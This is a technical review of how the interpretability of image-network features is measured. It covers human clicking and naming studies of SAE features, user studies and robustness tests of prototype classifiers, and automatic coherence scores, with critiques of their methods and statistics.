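The formula is meant to give every feature and network the same chance level. Colin and colleagues give 0.5 as the average score for random clicking, which is correct only when m is 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. Its score averages 0.25 if it lands below m and 0.75 if it lands above, so the overall average is 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 in the example. The formula therefore scores features that fire in a small region slightly too low, and the true chance level still varies somewhat between networks.

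Participants could also beat chance in this task by ignoring the explanation and clicking on the most prominent object, since ImageNet photographs usually show only one. This would help most with networks whose features tend to respond to the labelled object, and such features may well be more common in networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would measure the effect, but Colin and colleagues report such a control only for the older task.

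In the naming task, participants describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. The researchers cut a small square around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs and use CLIP to measure how similar the description is to each square. The description's score is the average of these similarities. Scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of a different feature scores 0.19 on average. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases and can't establish whether a description is correct. They used it for every network so that the bias would at least stay constant.

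### Six transformers compared

The study covered two transformers trained on class labels and four foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data to serve many purposes. For each network, Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer and a simple classifier that predicts ImageNet classes from the same layer. To choose features that mattered for the classifier's predictions, they took one image from each of ImageNet's broader categories and kept the three features that contributed most to the prediction for that image. Colin, Oliver and Serre describe this selection in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter account of the clicking experiment.

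The researchers tested many features a few times each because a pilot study had shown that a network's average stabilises faster with more features than with more judgements of the same features. After removing features that fire on almost every image, they had between 545 and 1,305 features per network. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

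| Network | Trained on | Clicking (median, %) | Naming (median) | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0% |
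| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than networks trained on labels. The naming scores fit this conclusion, although the differences are small. The clicking scores are more mixed. ViT-B is clearly ahead, and SigLIP and DINOv2 are clearly behind, but ViT-S leads DINOv3 by only 0.3 points and CLIP by 0.6. ViT-S is also smaller than the other five networks. The networks' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.84.

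The researchers also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which was not significant. But with only six networks, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation between naming scores and performance at dividing an image into labelled regions was −0.77, just under that threshold. Better networks do not always have clearer features, since DINOv2 was the most accurate on ImageNet and had the lowest clicking score.

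The best predictor of interpretability was locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If every pixel has the same value, the ratio of the two equals √n and H is 0. If only one pixel is active, the ratio is 1 and H is 1. Average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with the naming score.

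A feature that responds to a small area, such as a dog's ear, gives people something definite to look for. When a feature responds across half the scene, people have to guess what its many regions have in common. But locality may also make the tests easier. The naming task compares descriptions with small squares around the point where the feature responds most strongly, and a small square captures a local feature better than a diffuse one. When the researchers used whole photographs instead, the two networks trained on labels still came first, so the squares can't explain the whole result. The formula used to score the clicking task doesn't explain it either, because it is harsher on local features.

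DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. This is a further hint that local features help people with the task, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories. In the test, people pick the odd one out of three images, and a network agrees with them if the same image is the least similar in its activations. On one set of judgements, agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with the clicking score and 0.85 with the naming score. On a second set, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement about fine visual details, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, did not predict interpretability. The researchers tested about ten properties on six networks, so the result for broad categories, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04,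 could be a coincidence and is much weaker than the result for locality.

### Confidence is a poor guide to understanding

Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on clicking and second to last on naming. Its lead in confidence was small, since the networks' averages differed by only 0.3 on a five-point scale. Across the networks in the table, confidence had almost no correlation with the clicking score. Colin and colleagues warn that a network can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

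Confidence sometimes tracks accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. They also asked participants to rate, from −100 to 100, how well the synthetic images explained the photographs that most strongly activated a channel. The ratings varied greatly between people and averaged near zero, even though the same kind of image helped people reach 82% accuracy. These ratings alone would have understated how much the images helped. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and could not explain how.

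### Are decomposed features easier to predict than neurons?

The comparison of six transformers can't show whether SAE features are easier to understand than the original neurons, because it tested only SAE features. Those from some networks were easier to understand than those from others, but the neurons might have shown the same pattern. The pilot study did use 80 of DINOv2's neurons, which scored 0.56 on average. Colin and colleagues used the pilot only to plan the main study and do not compare this score with the 71% for DINOv2's SAE features. The two scores may not be comparable, because the SAE features had been chosen for their importance to a classifier.

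*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tests the question directly with the forced-choice task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) published a revised version as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The researchers started from 80 neurons spread over the layers of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied NMF to the layer's activations for these images, which gave ten concept directions. They selected the direction that was strongest in the most images. Separate groups of participants judged the neurons and the selected directions.

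A second experiment made it harder to find the answer by elimination. The researchers looked for weakly activating images with the same class labels as the strongly activating ones, or with labels from the same broader category if they could not find enough. If a neuron's top images show dogs, for example, its weakly activating images should also show dogs or other animals, so participants can't simply reject everything that isn't an animal. The revised version of *Local vs distributed representations*, based on 16,835 responses from 481 participants, also covers VGG16, an older convolutional network:

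| Experiment | Neurons | NMF directions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, with matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

Decomposition helped in all three experiments, and in ResNet-50 it helped more in deeper layers. Matching the categories reduced people's accuracy on neurons most in the last group of layers, where neurons tend to respond to particular classes and elimination should work best. This suggests that elimination had hidden part of decomposition's benefit, although the difference between the two ResNet-50 experiments was not statistically significant. The matching was also imperfect, because images in many trials could be matched only by broad category. We would expect only moderate gains from this task even if decomposition separates concepts well, because people can often match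 a query image to one of a polysemantic neuron's several concepts.

Testing only one direction out of ten limits what the result means. The researchers argue that picking a direction at random would have been unfair, because a neuron probably mixes fewer than ten patterns and the spare directions would capture noise. Picking the direction that mattered most for the network's predictions would have favoured NMF, since they had not chosen the neurons that way. Their rule is a reasonable compromise, but anyone using the decomposition has to deal with all ten directions, including the noisy ones. The experiment shows that the main direction is clearer than the neuron it came from, but it did not test the other nine.

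The study also lacks a random control. Almost any way of sorting a neuron's top images makes them look more uniform, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from finding the network's concepts and how much from showing people a narrower set of pictures. To separate the two, a third group of participants could have judged images sorted by a random direction or by a simple clustering of the same activations.

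*Local vs distributed representations* uses the word "interpretable" cautiously. It describes the score as a measure of visual coherence, meaning how clearly a set of images belongs together, and notes that people can group images correctly without understanding what connects them. The 2024 version reports that removing an NMF direction usually lowered the network's class score more than removing a neuron did. The revised version concludes only that the directions matter at least as much as neurons.

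These results concern small NMF dictionaries, each fitted to the images that most strongly activate a single neuron. An SAE learns thousands of features for a whole layer at once and can fail in ways this design would not reveal, such as having a general dog feature that stays inactive whenever a spaniel appears. None of the experiments described here tested people on SAE features and neurons from the same network under matched conditions.

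### What preference ratings measure instead

Many developers ask people which explanation they prefer, which is quicker than testing their predictions. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) reports three such studies of a method called CEDAR. CEDAR rotates the vector that a network such as CLIP produces for an image, so that a few coordinates contain most of the information. Unlike an SAE, it adds no dimensions. It labels each new coordinate with the word whose CLIP vector points in the most similar direction.

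In the first study, 23 participants saw eight images, each with two lists of five concepts, one from CEDAR and the other from a recent type of SAE. They rated their preference between the lists on a five-point scale and tended to prefer CEDAR's. In the second study, 22 participants saw three concepts from each method, mixed together. For one image, CEDAR's concepts were "trees", "water" and "boat". Participants ticked all the concepts that were relevant to the image, and they ticked more of CEDAR's.

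These answers show that CEDAR's words described the eight images better, but not that people understand the coordinates behind the words. Suppose a coordinate labelled "dog" responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Participants shown a photograph of a dog would approve of the word "dog". They would discover the problem only if they had to predict the coordinate's response to a violin, and none of the three studies included a prediction task. A coordinate might also respond consistently to one visual pattern but get a poor label because the vocabulary has no word for it. Participants would reject the label, although they might do well in a clicking task. Researchers who run user studies of prototype classifiers have the same choice between asking what people like and testing what they can predict.

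Preferences also depend on which alternatives participants are shown. The first two studies compare CEDAR with one SAE and leave out the original coordinates, so they can't show that either method improves on the original network. The third study comes closer to that comparison. Kubaty and colleagues kept only a few coordinates of an image's representation, passed the result to a language model that writes captions, and asked 21 participants how well each caption described its image. With coordinates from the original representation, the captions rarely described the image. With CEDAR's coordinates, participants rated the captions almost as highly as those based on the full representation. This is good evidence that the rotation puts more of an image's content into a few coordinates. But the participants judged finished captions and never saw the coordinates, so a high rating doesn't mean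 they could tell what any single coordinate responds to.

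## Tests of prototype explanations

A prototype network predicts a class by comparing an image with its stored patches, so its explanation lists steps the network took. But the network makes these comparisons using vectors, and people see only the patches. Most tests of prototype explanations look for mismatches between what people see and what the network compares.

### From patches to a class score

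ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and records an image's highest similarity to each prototype. The similarity score rises steeply as the distance to a prototype approaches zero. An image of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of its own species, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.02, and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow prototype, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.31.

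A class's score is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the prototypes. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose a network classifies two species and has two prototypes for each. A photograph has similarities of 4 and 3 to the first species' prototypes, and 3.5 and 1 to the second's. The first species scores 7 − 0.5 × 4.5 = 4.75 and the second scores 4.5 − 0.5 × 7 = 1, so the network predicts the first.

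Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) describe the training procedure in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. The first stage adjusts the network so that every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class, and all its patches stay far from the prototypes of other classes. After the prototypes have moved onto real patches, the last stage adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The procedure doesn't reward matches for looking right to a person, so the network can match patches on any property that distinguishes the species.

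Later networks change parts of this design. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a prototype is present. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced ProtoPool in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. It lets classes share prototypes and needs about a tenth as many. PIP-Net uses each channel as a prototype, in place of prototype vectors, and illustrates it with the ten training patches that activate it most.

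### When a match is not a visible likeness

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, tested ProtoPNet's matches by altering images. According to Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPNet struggled with adversarial examples, which contain small pixel changes computed to mislead the network, and with image compression artefacts. People barely notice either kind of change. If such a change increased a patch's squared distance from a prototype from 0.02 to 0.31, its similarity score would drop from 3.95 to 1.45, although the bird would look the same.

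Adversarial changes mislead most image networks, including those without prototypes. They are more damaging here because a prototype explanation is supposed to show a likeness that people can check by eye. Compression is a more practical worry. If the training photographs of one species happened to be more heavily compressed, the network could learn to recognise the compression while the explanation showed a wing. Hoffmann and colleagues present their findings as a warning about prototype networks, not a case for abandoning them.

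Ordinary changes to an image can also alter which prototypes it matches. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head. After the crop, two of ProtoPNet's three most similar prototypes belonged to other species, while ProtoTree followed the same path through its tree as before. This is a single example, and they leave open why the two models responded differently.

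Even a stable match doesn't show which property of the patch mattered, since a patch of yellow wing has a colour, a shape and a texture. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) shifted the hues of bird photographs while keeping their brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, so it relied heavily on colour, which users could not have known from its patches. Their own network, LucidPPN, processes a greyscale image in one branch and only colours in another, then multiplies the two branches' similarities. Its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while the greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Users of LucidPPN can see whether a part matched in colour or in the other properties, but they can't separate shape from texture.

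### Whether the highlighted region is the right one

ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the image that supposedly matches a prototype. It places the box by enlarging a 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image. But each cell's vector also depends on pixels well outside that cell, so the box can be in the wrong place.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a case where the strongest similarities are on irrelevant background, but the box drawn around them includes part of the object. Someone who saw only the box would think the network had responded to the object. Davoodi et al. instead outline the region where the similarity map exceeds 70%. This removes the misleading corners of the box but still relies on the enlarged map highlighting the right pixels.

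Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this problem, which they call spatial misalignment. It alters the pixels outside the highlighted region and measures what happens to the match. Schlinge and colleagues use two of its measures in the following form. If s is the prototype's similarity before the change and s′ its similarity afterwards, the first measure is

|s − s′| / s

The second measure compares the highlighted box before and after the change. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, then subtracts the result from 1. If noise outside the box lowers a similarity from 4 to 3 and shifts the box by half its width, the first measure is 0.25. The shared area is half of each box and a third of the total, so the second measure is 0.67. Both would be 0 if the box contained everything that mattered.

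A high value means that pixels outside the box can change the score, but not necessarily that the prototype normally responds to what those pixels depict. The noise may have disturbed a fragile network, as compression does. Deletion tests, which remove parts of an explanation to see whether the output changes, have a similar problem.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues drew the region more carefully for ProtoPNet by tracing the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. The resulting highlights were finer and fell mostly along edges. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, the new method highlighted the beak, although the prototype's box showed the back of the head. The more precise location did not make it clearer what the prototype stood for.

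### Guessing the class from its prototypes

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also ran a small user study in which fifteen people saw the prototypes for a class and had to pick that class from ten everyday ImageNet classes. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

ProtoPNet's high score is limited evidence that participants understood its prototypes. The prototypes are patches from photographs of the class itself, and some of those for "snowmobile" show the whole vehicle, so participants could name the class without knowing what any prototype responds to. The comparison also puts ProtoTree at a disadvantage, because the prototypes near the top of its tree are shared by many classes and aren't meant to identify one.

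When the same people judged prototypes one at a time, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. For ProtoPNet, the two results are compatible because a class can be easy to guess even if most of its prototypes mean little to people. If each of a class's ten prototypes had an independent 27% chance of revealing the class, at least one would do so about 96% of the time.

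To see whether the prototypes separate concepts, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on generated pictures of simple shapes. The easiest set had three classes, each with two shapes that appeared in no other class. Ideally, each class would have one prototype per shape. Instead, the two prototypes for a class were similar, and prototypes often covered pieces of two shapes. The network didn't need to learn the second shape, since the first was enough to identify the class. In a harder set, where classes shared shapes, every prototype for one class showed background, yet accuracy was high.

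### Believing wrong predictions

An explanation might also help people notice when a network is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with nearly 1,000 participants. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that highlight important regions of an image, Grad-CAM and BagNet. There were two main tasks:

- In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right.
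- In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one.

The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer from general knowledge. They also used bird species, which most people can't tell apart.

In the agreement task, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, they picked the correct prediction only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. We would expect the same score if they knew one answer in five and guessed the rest. Even so, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

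Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched region of the image, and found that these ratings differed from the network's similarity scores. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' result but does not depend on manipulated images.

Davoodi and colleagues object that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. They also object that the study covered only two prototype networks and one set of images for them, and that it showed the prototypes in misleading boxes. It hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. These objections apply most strongly to the similarity ratings and less to the distinction task, which has a right answer, although the missing scores may have made that task harder. In their own first experiment,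 Davoodi and colleagues avoid rating scales by showing people two prototypes from different methods and asking which is better, but this still collects opinions.

A later study repeated the agreement task with a new method. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, start from an ordinary trained classifier and leave most of it unchanged. They rotate the vector in each cell of its last grid, so that each new channel can stand for one concept. For each channel K, they then keep only the strongest positive and the strongest negative response anywhere in the image:

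max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K))

A new final layer sums these values with non-negative weights. The rotation and the final layer must learn to classify from very few responses per channel, which encourages distinct information in each channel. Five training patches illustrate each channel, as in a prototype network.

For each data set, 60 people saw an image with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Struski and colleagues compare the results with figures from *HIVE*. The table presents the numbers as shares of correct judgements, which is consistent with *HIVE*, where people accepted 60% of the wrong predictions as correct. The last column is the average of the two before it.

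| Explanation | Images | Correct predictions judged correctly | Wrong predictions judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | birds | 81% | 43% | 62% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73% | 46% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72% | 33% | 53% |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 71% | 45% | 58% |

Someone who believed every prediction would score 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the wrong ones, for an average of 50%. By this standard, prototypes helped a little with birds. On ImageNet, InfoDisent did no better than Grad-CAM's heatmaps overall, though it made people less inclined to believe predictions. Struski and colleagues conclude that their participants were less overconfident than random guessers. This is hard to accept for birds, because participants believed 57% of the wrong predictions and random guessers would have believed half.

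### Choosing between two explanations

Several recent studies use an easier version of the distinction task. Participants see an image and the explanations for the two classes that the network found most likely, without any scores, and say which class it chose. Guessing gives 50%. Pach and colleagues had 30 people judge LucidPPN and another 30 judge PIP-Net, with ten questions each. Struski and colleagues tested InfoDisent on 60 people per data set, with 20 questions each, and set their results beside figures from earlier papers. These are the results for birds, including ProtoConcepts, a variant of ProtoPNet that illustrates each prototype with several patches:

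| Explanation | Correct answers | Share known, if people guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% | 20% |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% | 24% |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% | 29% |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | 36% |

All except ProtoPNet were significantly better than guessing. InfoDisent also beat guessing on ImageNet, with 59.3%. The order within the table is less certain, because most of the figures come from separate studies with different participants and images. LucidPPN and PIP-Net were compared in the same experiment, where a one-sided test for an advantage of LucidPPN gave a p-value of 0.044. A two-sided test would have given about 0.09.

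Beating chance in this task shows that the pictures contain a visible clue to the predicted class, which people can use without learning anything about how the network works. Pach and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the network's choice was always the true species. A participant could therefore pick the patches that looked more like the bird. People who did this on misclassified images would tend to choose the true species and get the network's decision wrong.

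Here too, a useful control would be to replace the prototypes with random patches from training photographs of the same two species. If people did just as well with these, the learned prototypes would have added nothing beyond pictures of the right bird. None of these studies reports such a control. A tiny p-value can't take its place, since it means only that the result is unlikely to be luck, and with enough answers even a score of 52% would be statistically significant.

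It also matters which wrong option people are shown, as it did when they had to predict which of two images activates a neuron. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no photographs. It rotates the channels of a trained classifier and reverses the rotation in the final layer, so the predictions don't change. An image generator then makes pictures that activate one channel strongly relative to the others, and these serve as prototypes. The method starts its search for a channel's prototypes from the name of a class whose generated pictures activate that channel well.

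Participants in the study by Borycki and colleagues chose between two explanations for an image, one that had started from the names of strongly activated classes and one that had started from randomly selected classes. On ImageNet, they chose the first 73% of the time. Borycki and colleagues list this beside 59% for InfoDisent, but the 59% matches the figure from InfoDisent's own study, where the alternative was the network's second choice. Pictures based on a random class are much easier to reject, since the random class for a photograph of a tortoise might be a teapot. The spread of the answers and the p-value together suggest only 60 to 80 answers. Accuracy on birds was lower, as we would expect if people were mainly recognising the kind of object.

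The same participants also ranked explanations from ProDG, InfoDisent and an earlier method, EPIC, by how well they reflected the decision. ProDG's average rank was 1.85, InfoDisent's was 1.95 and EPIC's was 2.20, where 1 is best. Borycki and colleagues report that ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. If the average ranks are correct, this can't be, because ProDG is closer to InfoDisent than to EPIC. Participants couldn't know what the decision was based on, so the ranks measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

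### Scoring prototypes without participants

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four collections of photographs, using 22 measures that need no participants. PIP-Net did best overall. On birds, it was the most accurate, at 74.0% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. It also had far fewer active prototypes per image. An average bird photograph activated 68 prototypes in PIP-Net and 1,348 of the 2,000 in ProtoPNet, counting every prototype with at least a tenth of the highest similarity. An explanation usually shows only a few of the active prototypes. Most of the others have zero weight for the predicted species, but some of them help explain why the network rejected the other 199 species.

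Two of PIP-Net's other advantages partly follow from its design. Its prototypes were the most stable when the researchers slightly changed an image's colours and added noise, blur and compression. But PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered views of the same patch and learns to give both the same prototype, so the test resembles its training. Its prototypes also responded at clearly different places in the image, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign of disentanglement. PIP-Net makes the prototypes compete for each patch, so two of them are unlikely to respond most strongly in the same place, but this doesn't prevent a single prototype from responding to a head in one photograph and a wing in another.

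ProtoPNet has an optional step that removes prototypes thought to show background. When Schlinge and colleagues applied it, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they infer that these prototypes still contributed to the predictions. But the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy rose slightly on another data set.

These measures can contradict what people report. Rymarczyk and colleagues designed ProtoPool to avoid background prototypes. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everything gets a low score. Forty people rated how salient the highlighted features were, from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.66 with this similarity score and 2.85 with ProtoPNet's. But among the networks that Schlinge and colleagues tested on birds, ProtoPool's highlights overlapped most with the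 background. Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPool differently and drew the highlights by another method, which may explain the conflict. A compact highlight can also stand out to people even when it lies on the background, so salience ratings are weak evidence that a prototype shows part of the bird.

### Letting users split a prototype

Prototypes that mix concepts are the counterpart of polysemantic neurons, and users can help to separate them. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, built a tool for PIP-Net called YoursProtoP. It works in three steps:

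1. The user flags a prototype as inconsistent and labels its patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
2. The tool duplicates the prototype, along with its weights for each class.
3. It trains one copy to respond to the patches labelled A and the other to those labelled B, while the rest of the network stays fixed. It then briefly retrains the two copies' class weights.

To save users from checking hundreds of prototypes, the tool looks for those whose patches form separate groups in the network's feature space. Michalski and colleagues tested the ten most divided prototypes for each of three data sets, with 18 people per set:

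| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column shows that the automatic search finds prototypes that people also consider mixed. It doesn't show how common such prototypes are, because the researchers chose the worst ones. The low agreement for pets may mean that those prototypes mix more than two concepts, which a single split can't separate.

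On birds, the researchers also used an objective measure called purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than the users' verdicts, because the same users had just flagged the prototypes and chosen how to divide them, and they would probably have approved of many other splits too. A fairer test would show new participants these splits alongside random ones, without saying which was which.

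Splitting more prototypes may also make the network less accurate, as it did on generated pictures of birds, where the researchers knew every part exactly.

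## Automatic scores of how coherent a feature is

An SAE that expands a 768-dimensional vector by a factor of 64 has 49,152 features. Testing them all with human participants would cost about $175,000 at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet, and a developer who changed the training settings would have to pay for the tests again. Researchers therefore often compute scores instead. They compare the images that activate a feature, check whether a written description predicts its activations, or use a model to judge whether the images belong together. These scores measure coherence, meaning how well the inputs that activate a feature fit together.

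### Comparing the images that activate a feature

The monosemanticity score comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a separate project from LucidPPN. It uses a second network, the image encoder, to turn each image into a vector. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest in the image set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

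MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. This is an average similarity in which a pair counts heavily only if both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and all the others in the set have 0:

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
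| First and third | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Second and third | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Total | 1.28 | | 0.816 |

The score is 0.816/1.28, or about 0.64, while a plain average of the three similarities would be 0.43. A single weakly activating image has little effect on the score. If the third image's activation were only 0.05, the score would be 0.75, close to the 0.8 that the first two images would get alone.

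Weakly activating images can still dominate the score if there are many of them. If two images have activations of 1 and a thousand others have 0.05, pairs of weak images account for over 90% of the total weight. This matters for the original neurons, which, unlike SAE features, are rarely at zero. Rescaling sets a neuron's lowest activation to 0, so an image with a middling activation can get a weight of about a half. The neuron's score then approaches the average similarity of all the images in the set, regardless of what its top images show.

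The published averages fit this explanation. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the neurons in CLIP's last layer average 0.0135 when DINOv2 is the encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. When the encoder is a smaller version of CLIP, the same neurons average 0.48, again with almost no spread. Hundreds of neurons are unlikely to all be equally polysemantic, so the score probably can't distinguish between them.

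SAE features for the same layer have average scores between 0.12 and 0.23 with DINOv2. Pach and colleagues also found that about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons when the SAE was no larger than the layer. They conclude that SAEs separate concepts better. That may be true, but some of the gap comes from comparing units that are usually zero with units that almost never are.

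The C-Score avoids this problem by using only a unit's top images. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, computes it as the average pairwise similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most, again giving more weight to stronger activations. It measures similarity in the activation space of the network under study, before any splitting, so the score needs no separate encoder.

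Both scores can favour narrow features over broad ones. The preprint describes a Matryoshka SAE, whose features form nested groups, trained on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The first group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, which pushes its features to be general. Average monosemanticity rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A feature for all birds can score lower than a feature for one species because it responds to more varied photographs, even though each represents a single concept. A feature for stripes might score even lower, because the encoder compares whole images, and a zebra, a shirt and an awning have little else in common.

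### Whether similarity scores match people's judgements

Pach and colleagues checked their score against the judgments of 71 people on 1,000 pairs of units, most of them SAE features. For each pair, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit and chose the set that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each pair. The majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 56.6% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and in all pairs whose scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

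The overall figure of 82.8% is calculated as if small and large differences were equally common, but two features picked at random from one of these SAEs differ by only about 0.2 on average. From the preprint's results for each size of difference, we estimate that people would agree with the score on roughly two thirds of such pairs.

The study also validates the score only as a measure of how similar images look, because participants judged that similarity and never had to predict a feature's response to a new image. If a feature's 16 top images all show koalas, both people's ratings and the score will be high, even if the feature also responds to violins at half the strength.

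Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared an automatic method with people's predictions by replacing the participants in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues with a simple rule. The rule compares each of the two query images with the nine strongly activating references and picks the query with the closest match. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares a trained network's responses to two images at several layers.

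The rule's choices agreed most closely with people's choices in the early layers of ResNet-50, where agreement reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was weaker in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues restricted the rest of their analysis to an early layer. This is a serious limitation because most concept decompositions of image networks work on the last layers, where units respond to whole objects.

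Even if the rule agreed perfectly with people, it would not be a test for polysemantic neurons, because a match with any one reference image is enough. A person can succeed with the neuron for dogs, violins and oceans in the same way. Klindt and colleagues also found that the rule's accuracy was often at its maximum, so it couldn't separate good units from very good ones. For their main results they used the average similarity of a unit's top five images. This average would be low for the mixed neuron. If its top five were two dogs, two violins and an ocean, only two of the ten pairs would show the same thing. But they checked the matching rule against people, not the average, so the evidence for the average is indirect.

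### Descriptions that have to predict activations

A simulation score (SIM) is closer to the experiments in which people predict a feature's response. One model describes the feature, and a second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new inputs. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, as in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

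Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to SAEs for image networks:

1. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and a captioning model, LLaVA, describes every cell in words.
2. A language model receives the captions for five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
3. The language model then receives the captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells from its own sentence.
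4. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

According to its description, one feature responds to green vegetation. The model predicted 9 for several cells where the activation was 5, but the feature still scored 0.76 because the score is a correlation, which does not depend on the overall scale. As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions for one SAE. Its average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the cells show.

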